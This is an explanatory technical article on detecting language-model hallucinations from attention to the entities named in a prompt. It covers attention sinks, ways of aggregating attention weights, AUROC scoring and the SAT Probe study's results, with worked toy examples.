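# Attention to entity mentions in the prompt as a sign of hallucination in language models

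## How attention carries information from the prompt to the answer

Language models sometimes make statements that are false, or that the documents they were given do not support, in the same fluent prose as everything else they write. Researchers call this hallucination. One proposed way to detect it is to examine the model's attention while it answers. Attention is the model's only mechanism for moving information from one place in a text to another. A correct answer to a question about a person or a film depends on the name in the question, so if the model hardly attended to that name while producing the answer, the answer may be a guess. Whether this inference is sound depends on what attention computes and what a large or small amount of it means.

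### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then revises the vectors in a series of layers. Most major models still follow the transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

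Anything in the prompt that influences the answer therefore has to reach the last position through attention. This can take more than one step. For example, a fact can move from a name to a comma in layer 5, then from the comma to the last position in layer 20.

Attention runs in several heads side by side, each with its own learned parameters. From every token's current vector a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it copies. In matrix form, with one row per token:

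$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and dividing them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a range where training works. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. This gives the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 in each row. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

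A toy head with $d_k=4$ shows the arithmetic. The text is "LeBron James plays", preceded by a start marker, as is common, and each word counts as one token. The model is about to write the next word, so the relevant row is the one for "plays", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |
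| LeBron | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| James | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |
| plays | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |

The exponentials add up to 31.19, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. Because the weights in a row sum to 1, raising one token's score lowers the weights on the others. If the marker's scaled score rises from 3 to 4, the weight on "James" falls from 0.237 to 0.112, although "James" and its match with the query are unchanged. A low weight on a name can therefore result from a high score for another token in the prompt.

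A real model also computes many such rows, one per head for every token it writes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and the 405B version has 16,128 across 126. Measuring "the attention to LeBron James" therefore requires a rule for combining thousands of numbers.

### Weight and contribution

The weight fixes what fraction of a token's content a head copies. How much arrives also depends on the content. The attention contribution from token $j$ to position $i$ in one head is

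$$\mathbf{a}_{i,j}=\alpha_{i,j}\,(\mathbf{x}_j W_V)\,W_O$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight, $\mathbf{x}_j$ the token's current vector, $W_V$ the matrix that produces the value, and $W_O$ the matrix that maps the value back to the size of the main vector. In the toy head, suppose the transformed content of the opening marker has length 0.1 and that of "James" has length 5. The marker holds 0.644 of the weight and adds a vector of length 0.064. "James" holds 0.237 and adds a vector of length 1.18, about eighteen times as long.

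Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and tested it on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier studies had found very large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two paragraphs. Most of that apparent importance disappeared when Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed content vector. For the separator marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Names are ordinary words in this sense, so the weight may be a passable stand-in for the contribution when comparing names with each other, but a poor one when the comparison includes markers and punctuation. Length also has limits. It measures how much a token adds but not what it adds, so a long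 vector can carry the wrong fact, and vectors added by two heads can cancel each other.

### Attention sinks

The toy marker, which has a large weight and little content, resembles what happens in real models. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on natural text and 91% did on random strings of tokens, where the first token had no meaning. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of the other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 and still found sinks in 46% of the heads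 in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the pattern it responds to is absent from the text. Putting that weight on a token with almost no content comes close to doing nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it puts its weight on the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector of the tokens they plotted. They argue that this behavior stops the vectors of different tokens from blending into one another over many layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) attributes the use of the first position to the attention mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so no other token's content ever mixes into it.

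Averaging attention over all heads of a large model therefore measures mostly sinks. It is less clear whether the sinks can be discarded. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place and then removed it, the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

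Sinks are avoidable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed them without making the model worse at predicting text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) eliminated them in models of 1 and 15 billion parameters by adding a learned gate after the attention step. A weight of 0.05 on a name may therefore mean something different in a model where a sink absorbs most of the row's weight than in a model without sinks.

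### How a model recalls a fact

The idea of monitoring attention to entities grew out of research on factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". To find which internal vectors carried the answer, they ran the prompt again with noise added to the vectors of the subject, "Space Needle", then a third time with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its clean state, and checked whether the right answer came back.

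The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the feed-forward parts mattered far more than attention (a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6), while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

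In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 queries for each model. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers translated these enriched vectors into words, close to half of the top 50 came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position, where attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

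In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the final answer was the top word in the attention output of at least one layer. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting information as well as copying it. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, which shows that the prediction depended on it.

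These older findings come from models that are tiny by present standards, and a third of the queries showed no such extraction by attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward parts in GPT-type models but reports that Alibaba's Qwen models keep factual associations more in the attention parts. In both designs, information about the subject still has to reach the last position, and a detector would monitor that transfer.

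If this account is broadly right, the early layers can add little to the name of a basketball player the model has stored almost no facts about. Heads that retrieve a sport or a birth year find no good match and put most of their weight on the attention sink, or they attend to the name and copy a vector that contains little information. The name can also contribute little when the model has stored many facts about the player, if the last position draws on the rest of the sentence instead and the word "plays" alone makes some popular sport likely. The answer is doubtful in both cases.

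The account also allows for the opposite pattern. A head can attend strongly to an obscure name and extract an attribute that belongs to a famous namesake. A correct answer can come with little direct attention from the last position if the information passed through other tokens first. Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their results could not show what attention does in an error. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), who took up that question in *Attention Satisfies*, note that one could have expected more attention in hallucinations rather than less, so the direction of the effect has to be determined by experiment.

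### Two kinds of hallucination

A factual error is a false answer that the model gives from memory, with no evidence in the prompt, such as "LeBron James professionally plays baseball." Yuksekgonul and colleagues define it more generally. They treat a question as a set of constraints, each of which the answer passes or fails, and count the answer as a factual error if it fails any of them. For example, if someone asks for a film by a certain director that won a certain award, a film by that director that didn't win the award is a factual error.

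A contextual hallucination is an answer, or part of one, that the supplied context does not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a prompt which states that Google was founded in 2001. If a model answers 1998, the year is correct, but the answer is still a contextual hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. The account of recall from memory applies here only by analogy, because the answer should come from the context. Weak attention to the context therefore suggests that the model is answering from memory.

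Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead, but define them differently. Hajji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts or goes beyond the input, and extrinsic if it has no grounding in the training data. In an older usage from summarization research, intrinsic output contradicts the source text, and extrinsic output adds something that cannot be checked against it. If a model summarizes a company report and invents a founding date that the report never mentions, the mistake is intrinsic by Hajji and colleagues' definition and extrinsic by the older one. Scores for "intrinsic hallucination" from two papers may therefore measure different errors.

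### Probes and AUROC

Reading a thousand attention maps per token by eye is impractical, so researchers often train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of the model's internal values as input and predicts something about the output, here whether the answer is wrong. The SAT Probe of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for instance, uses the attention to the constraint tokens to predict whether the answer satisfies the constraint. Training requires answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can also succeed just by recognizing the topic of the question. If questions about films are harder than questions about cities, and attention patterns differ between the two, the probe may learn to recognize film questions.

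Detectors are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. If a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

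The figure does not depend on how common errors are, which helps when comparing detectors but can mislead in practice. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones will raise 225 flags, of which 190 are false alarms.

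## How to measure attention to the entities a question requires

Different rules for combining a model's attention weights can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it attended to an entity. The example throughout is a question from the test set of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway from the years 1923-1939. The prompt supplies the opening of the reply, "The name of such a book is". A correct answer must fit both required entities, the author and the dates. All weights quoted for this question are invented for illustration.

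### Marking the required entities

The first step is to identify which tokens make up each entity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their questions from templates, so they knew where each entity appeared. They acknowledge that isolating these tokens in an arbitrary question may be difficult.

For other questions, a human reader or an entity recognizer (a program that labels names, places and dates in text) has to mark the entities. A recognizer would probably find "Ernest Hemingway" and "1923-1939". It would probably skip "book", which also matters because a Hemingway short story from 1933 would be a wrong answer. It would also have little to mark in another question from the same test set, which asks for a word that starts with u and ends with d. A recognizer also marks irrelevant names, so if the user adds that a friend in Chicago recommended Hemingway, the total includes attention to "Chicago".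 A human reader can leave Chicago out, but two readers may disagree on whether the dates begin at "1923" or at "published".

The marked words then have to be matched to tokens, and tokenizers split words differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models and shows that Llama 2 splits "Tuesday" into three tokens while Mistral keeps it whole. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits turns "1923-1939" into nine tokens.

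### Choosing the attending position

Each row of attention weights belongs to one attending position. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the row for the last prompt token, here "is", because the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also measures attention to a person's name when the model generates the first token of a fact about that person.

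This works well when the first token contains the answer, as with a birth year. It works less well for book titles. *The Sun Also Rises* (1926) meets both requirements and *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) fails the date requirement, but both titles start with "The", so the row at "is" comes too early to distinguish them.

The alternative is to read a row for every answer token, but researchers disagree about which row to use for each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use the row that produced the token, so "Sun" gets the row at "The". Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, point out that this row is the same whichever word the model then picks. If the model samples its words, one run can continue with "Sun" and another with "Old" from identical attention weights, so any measure of that row gives the right and wrong titles the same score. They therefore use the following row, where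 "Sun" or "Old" is itself the attending position. This row shows what the model drew on after choosing the word, while the earlier row shows what fed into the choice.

Averaging over the whole answer includes words that have little to do with the entities. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) separates linking words, such as "the" and "which", from content words. Linking words depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while content words also depended on distant context. The paper measured this by tracing the output backward through the network, not from attention weights, but the result suggests that a long, wordy answer can have low average attention to the entities just because it contains many linking words. Matys and colleagues average over sliding windows of eight tokens, which at least keeps the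 rest of a long answer from diluting the effect of a doubtful phrase.

The attention rows can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) give the context and the finished answer to a smaller model and measure that model's attention. This method can check answers from models whose weights are not public. But it only measures how the smaller model relates the answer to the context, so it cannot show which tokens the original model attended to.

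Some models also limit how far back a token can attend. Matys and colleagues kept their texts within 4,096 tokens for this reason. In a layer with such a limit, an entity too far back gets zero attention weight whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Combining the tokens of one mention

Suppose one head's row at "is" looks like this.

| Tokens | Weight |
|---|---|
| opening marker | 0.70 |
| "Ernest" | 0.02 |
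| "Hem" | 0.03 |
| "ingway" | 0.07 |
| "1923-1939" (nine tokens together) | 0.01 |
| all other tokens | 0.17 |

The author's name has a sum of 0.12, a maximum of 0.07, a mean of 0.04 and a last-token weight of 0.07.

The sum of the weights on a mention's tokens is the attention mass on the mention, and it favors long mentions. If each of the nine date tokens had a weight of 0.015, the dates would total 0.135, more than the name, even though the name's strongest token would still have nearly five times the weight of any date token. The maximum avoids this problem but depends on the tokenizer. If a name has a mass of 0.12, its maximum is 0.12 when the name is one token, but 0.04 when it is three tokens with equal weights. The mean falls whenever a mention includes a token that receives no attention.

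One reason to use only the last token is that a token can draw only on text before it, so the vector at "Ernest" contains nothing about the surname. Meng and colleagues also found that recall of a fact depended most on the subject's last token. But using the last token doesn't work for every name. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw very little attention on "Jr." and the most on "Oubre", which is one reason they chose the maximum across the name's tokens.

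### Combining heads and layers

Keeping every head separate and fitting a probe to weight them loses the least information. This gives 1,024 numbers per entity for Llama 2 7B and 5,120 for the 70B version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the coefficients to zero, which selects heads automatically. Matys and colleagues tried several ways of selecting heads. In one, they added a column of random numbers to the data and kept only the heads with larger coefficients than that column.

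A selection of attention heads is valid only for the model it came from. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They took a word that both models had hallucinated, "Sunday" in a restaurant's opening hours, and computed how strongly each head attended to the prompt relative to the answer so far. When they matched heads by layer and head number, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 such words, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

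Averaging removes the need for labeled answers but mixes useful heads with uninformative ones. Restricting the average to certain layers can help. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* averages over layers 12 to 24 of 28, because attention to names peaked there. Hajji and colleagues compared one selected head per layer with the mean of all heads, using a score based on attention to the preceding token. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the selected head did slightly better on passages that contradict themselves (AUROC 0.709 against 0.696), while the mean did slightly better on all datasets combined (0.791 against 0.784).

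Neither rule catches information that travels through an intermediate token. Hajji and colleagues also tested attention rollout, which tracks these indirect routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Rollout first averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix to account for the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. Suppose a comma gives half its weight to "Hemingway" in one layer, and in the next layer the last position gives 0.4 to the comma and only 0.02 to the name. Averaging with the identity matrix halves these weights, so the route through the comma contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The direct route contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 if the name gave itself no weight in the earlier layer. Direct attention alone would therefore miss ten elevenths of the connection. Rollout still uses only weights, so it ignores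 the length of each token's content vector.

### Weights, contributions and the sink

The same steps work with contribution lengths in place of weights, but the order of adding and measuring then matters, because vectors from different heads can cancel each other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added the vectors of a layer's heads before measuring length when they charted attention by layer, but measured each head separately for their probe. The probe did better overall with plain weights than with contribution lengths, although the two tied at 0.81 on players' birth years with Llama 2 7B. Unlike a plain sum of weights, the probe has one coefficient per head, so it can partly compensate for heads whose outputs differ in scale.

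Anyone who measures attention by its weights must also decide how to treat the attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines sink mass as the share of attention on the first position. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 160 tokens, the first position would receive 1/160 of it, so a sink mass near 0.5 is about eighty times the even share.

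One remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. In the row above, this raises the author's share from 0.12 to 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. But rescaling can also inflate the share from an idle head. A head with 0.99 on the first token and 0.008 on the name ends up with 0.80 on the name. Matys and colleagues avoid rescaling because it discards the original size of the weights. For measures that need a full distribution, they append the missing remainder as one extra entry.

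Dropping only the first token may also leave some attention sinks in place. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) cites studies that found sinks on tokens with little meaning and no fixed position. Removing the tokens with the largest weights risks removing evidence too. In *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), which deals with models that read images, scores on a standard test rose as the number of removed tokens increased from 2 to 10, then fell as more were removed. In one example, the tokens ranked 11th and 12th were part of the evidence. It is safer to identify sinks as tokens that have large weights and short content vectors across many unrelated prompts than to identify them by their rank in the prompt under study.

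### Covering more than one entity

The Hemingway question has two requirements, so the two masses need a joint measure. Let $m_k$ be the mass on entity $k$ of $K$. The total adds the masses, and the minimum takes the smallest. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the model divides its attention among the entities:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{m_k}{\sum_j m_j}$$

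It is 0 when one entity has all the mass and 1 when the entities have equal shares.

| Illustration | Hemingway | 1923-1939 | Total | Minimum | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Even | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Even but weak | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The total is higher for the uneven case than for the even one, while the minimum and the entropy are higher for the even one. The total is the right measure of whether the model drew on the question's entities at all, and the minimum is the right measure of whether it neglected one of them. In the uneven case, one would expect an error such as *The Old Man and the Sea*, which fits the author but not the dates. Entropy describes only the balance, as the last case shows, so it should be reported with the total. For the three cases, the remainder method of Matys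 and colleagues gives unnormalized entropies of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.02 bits, which reflect both amount and balance.

Taking the minimum assumes that equal attention masses mean the same thing for different entities. If dates usually draw less attention than names, the minimum will nearly always be the mass on the dates, whether the answer is right or wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this problem by using a probe to convert attention into the probability that the answer meets each requirement, then multiplying the probabilities. For example, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, while 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, so the product is lower when one requirement is unlikely to be met, even though the sums are equal. Multiplying treats the requirements as independent, but an author and the years of his career are related. Both the product and the minimum suit only questions that join their requirements with "and".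 If a question asks for a book by Hemingway or Fitzgerald, ignoring one of the names may be harmless.

Entropy over entities differs from the entropy of a whole row, which many detectors use. Volodichev and colleagues compute row entropy along with the largest weight and the effective support, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the "LeBron James plays" row in the previous section, the effective support is 2.1, about what an even split between two tokens would give. Swapping the weights of the opening marker and "James" would leave it at 2.1. These measures show how concentrated the attention is, but not whether it falls on a required entity or on the sink.

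### Two arithmetic traps

Averaging attention over all earlier positions produces a number that depends almost entirely on length. Because the weights in a row sum to 1, the mean over the $n-1$ positions before token $n$ is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\alpha_{n,j}=\frac{1-\alpha_{n,n}}{n-1}$$

where $\alpha_{n,n}$ is the weight the token puts on itself. With 200 earlier tokens, the mean is 0.005 if that weight is zero and 0.0045 if it is 0.1. It makes no difference whether the rest went to "Hemingway" or to the opening marker.

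Hajji and colleagues tested two versions of their score, one using this average and the other using the mean over input tokens. With one selected head per layer, both versions had an AUROC of 0.7222 for Qwen 2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages. The researchers attribute such near-identical results to generally low attention values, but dividing by the number of tokens guarantees low values. For example, a mean over 300 input tokens cannot exceed 1/300, or about 0.003. The score multiplies the confidence carried over from the previous token by the mean, which is small enough in both versions to remove nearly all of that confidence. The AUROC is therefore poor evidence that attention to the input in particular reveals these errors.

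Sums and means can also rank the context and the answer in opposite orders. If a row has mass 0.6 on 100 context tokens and 0.3 on 10 answer tokens, the context receives twice as much attention as the answer by sum but a fifth as much by mean (0.006 per token against 0.03). The context's share of the two is 0.67 using sums and 0.17 using means.

Published detectors use both sums and means. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use means to define the lookback ratio, a widely used comparison of attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) uses sums for a similar score in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On its own, that score located hallucinated tokens with an AUROC of 0.52 on one dataset and 0.42 on another, about as well as guessing. This result is weak evidence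 about a ratio of means, because it concerns only sums in an unusual kind of model.

The summed attention on a passage tends to fall as the answer grows. With a 100-token passage and no other prompt text, evenly spread attention puts 0.91 of its mass on the passage after 10 answer tokens and 0.50 after 100. A detector that treats a falling sum as a warning would then flag the end of every long answer. Matys and colleagues address this by giving the classifier the passage's share of the total length as an extra feature. Means correct for length directly, but they measure the attention an average context token received, not the total the context received.

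### Control comparisons

An attention mass of 0.12 on "Ernest Hemingway" is hard to judge without a baseline. An even share across all tokens is a poor baseline because the attention sink takes so much of the mass. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the even share for the name's three tokens is 0.075, so 0.12 looks unremarkable. But if the sink takes 0.70 and the other 39 tokens split the rest evenly, three tokens get only 0.023, and the name has about five times that.

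Random spans from the same prompt give a more realistic baseline. They should have as many tokens as the mention, be about as far from the attending position, and exclude known sinks. If three-token spans average 0.03 and nine-token spans average 0.05, the author's 0.12 is four times its baseline and the dates' 0.01 is a fifth of theirs. Dividing each entity's attention mass by its own baseline also makes the minimum across entities fairer. If attention to random spans separates right answers from wrong ones as well as attention to the entities does, the signal is not specific to the entities.

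Swapping entities tests whether attention follows a name's role in the question. For example, one prompt has a user mention having just finished a novel by Virginia Woolf and then ask for a book by Hemingway, and a second prompt swaps the two names. If attention tracks what the answer requires, Hemingway should receive more of it in the first prompt and Woolf should receive more in the second. If the same name receives more in both, the measure reflects something about that name, such as its fame. An effect of fame is plausible because Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict the popularity of basketball players from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

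A comparison between models can hold the name and its position constant. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports the change in attention to names relative to a baseline model trained only on facts it had already learned. Both models receive the same names, so a difference in attention cannot come from a name's length or fame.

A change in attention to the opening marker, which acts as a sink, can look like a change in attention to the name. Suppose a right answer comes with attention of 0.80 on the marker and 0.06 on "Hemingway", and a wrong answer with 0.90 and 0.03. Attention to the name is halved in the wrong answer, but its share of the attention outside the marker is the same in both, at 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 and 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. The sink therefore accounts for the whole difference. Attention to the sink may still be a useful warning sign, but it would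 indicate that heads are idle in general, not that the name in particular received too little attention. The marker should be excluded from the calculation but kept in the prompt, since a model trained with the marker can break down without it.

A detector should also beat a classifier that uses only the answer. On the unfiltered answers of HaluBench, a collection of contexts, questions and answers for testing hallucination detectors, Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.84 without using the context or any attention weights. They filtered the data before testing their own detectors on it.

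## Attention to a named entity when the model answers from memory

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a model attends differently to a required entity when its answer is wrong. They used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and supplied no documents, so every wrong answer was a factual error. Attention to the entity predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence in its answer did. Weak attention may not cause the errors, however, because the models attend less to obscure names and have also stored less about them.

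### Ten sets of questions

The study, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, writes the constraints in a question as a set of pairs:

$$\{(C_1,V_1),\dots,(C_K,V_K)\}$$

Here $C_k$ is the sequence of tokens that names required entity $k$, and the verifier $V_k$ is a procedure that returns 1 if the answer meets that requirement and 0 otherwise.

The researchers assembled ten datasets with 44,233 prompts in total. In seven datasets, each prompt has one required entity. Four of these come from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and three from CounterFact, a collection of facts that Meng and colleagues compiled. In the other three datasets, each prompt has two requirements, such as an author and a period. Each pair appears in both orders, so the 1,352 prompts that ask for a word by its first and last letters come from 676 pairs of letters.

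The verifiers are not equally reliable. For questions with one entity, the output had to begin with exactly the expected tokens, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong. For words, the verifier checked only the first and last letters, so an invented string such as "unfid" would pass. For books, the researchers searched Wikidata for the title the model gave. If they found no entry, they counted both requirements as failed. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 compared the question's author and dates with the entry. A real Hemingway title without an entry would therefore fail even the author requirement. The reported success rates for the 7B model also conflict, since 13% of book answers supposedly met both requirements but only 11% met the date requirement.

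### Popularity, attention and accuracy

The researchers first measured each entity's popularity by counting the site links on its Wikidata page, which lead to pages about the same subject on Wikipedia's language editions and related sites. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant have at least 90 links, while the Israeli player Gur Shelef has 10 or fewer. All three models gave the right birth year more often for popular players, and the larger models did better on the less popular ones.

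Next, the researchers used a linear regression to predict players' popularity from attention to their names. On players not used to fit the regression, the predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with actual popularity. The researchers included only the 4,022 players with 15 or more site links, about 30% of the dataset, because they found less meaningful signal below that level.

Accuracy on birth-year questions also rose with attention to the name. The researchers added up the lengths of the name's attention contributions over all layers, grouped the questions by this total and computed each group's accuracy. The result is the study's most direct evidence that more attention goes with correct answers, since it involves no trained classifier, but it covers only one or two kinds of question. The researchers also charted the 25 most confident and 25 least confident predictions layer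 by layer. The two sets differ strikingly, but selecting the extremes by confidence exaggerates the difference between a typical right answer and a typical wrong one.

A comparison of model sizes showed a similar pattern. When a player's name drew relatively strong attention in both a smaller and a larger model, both usually gave the right year. When the name drew such attention only in the larger model, often only that model was right. Because the researchers divided the attention totals by the largest value in the dataset, the chart compares players with one another and cannot show that larger models attend more to names in absolute terms.

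### How the SAT Probe works

For each requirement, the SAT Probe computes its probability as follows:

$$\hat{P}(V_k=1)=\sigma(w^{\top}A_k+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$A_k$ lists the maximum attention weight on any of the entity's tokens, for every head in every layer. The vector $w$ has one coefficient per head, and $b$ is a constant.

The researchers rescaled every entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training questions, then fitted the logistic regression. The penalty they used is called L1, and in its usual form this method chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

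$$\lVert w\rVert_1+C\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}A_i+b)}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if training answer $i$ met the requirement and −1 if it did not. The first term, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, is the penalty. A small $C$ gives it more influence, and the researchers set $C$ to 0.05. They repeated the experiment with ten random divisions into training and test questions.

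An invented probe with three heads shows the calculation for the Hemingway question. The attention columns are in standard deviations above or below the average, and the constant is −0.4. Both requirements share the same coefficients for simplicity, but the researchers fitted a separate probe for each kind of requirement.

| Head | Coefficient | Attention to "Ernest Hemingway" | Attention to "1923-1939" |
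|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Third | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The score for the author is 1.2 + 0.25 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.45, which gives a probability of $\sigma(1.45)$, or 0.81. The score for the dates is −0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −1.9, which gives 0.13. The estimated chance that the answer meets both requirements is 0.81 × 0.13, or about 0.11. The dates are the likely problem because their probability is much lower.

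Because the probe uses only the row at the last prompt token, it predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly and does not examine the answer. In the experiments the model always generated the most likely token, so each prompt had only one answer.

For most datasets, the researchers could predict the 7B and 13B models' failures about as accurately from the first half of the layers as from all of them. Stopping there would save half the computing time on questions the model was going to get wrong. With the 70B model, stopping early made the predictions slightly worse.

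### Attention compared with confidence

The natural baseline for the SAT Probe is the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. Measuring confidence requires neither access to attention nor labels for the required entities. The table compares the AUROC of the two methods.

| Question | Prompts | Confidence, 7B | Attention, 7B | Confidence, 70B | Attention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
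| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Organization's headquarters | 756 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
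| Book by author and period | 1,492 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 1,290 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Word by first and last letter | 1,352 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the four large Wikidata datasets, confidence did better than attention at every model size, including 13B. For birth years, the gap grew from 0.01 with the smallest model to 0.10 with the largest. Attention did better on mother tongue and citizenship at every size, and it did better in six of the nine comparisons on questions with two requirements.

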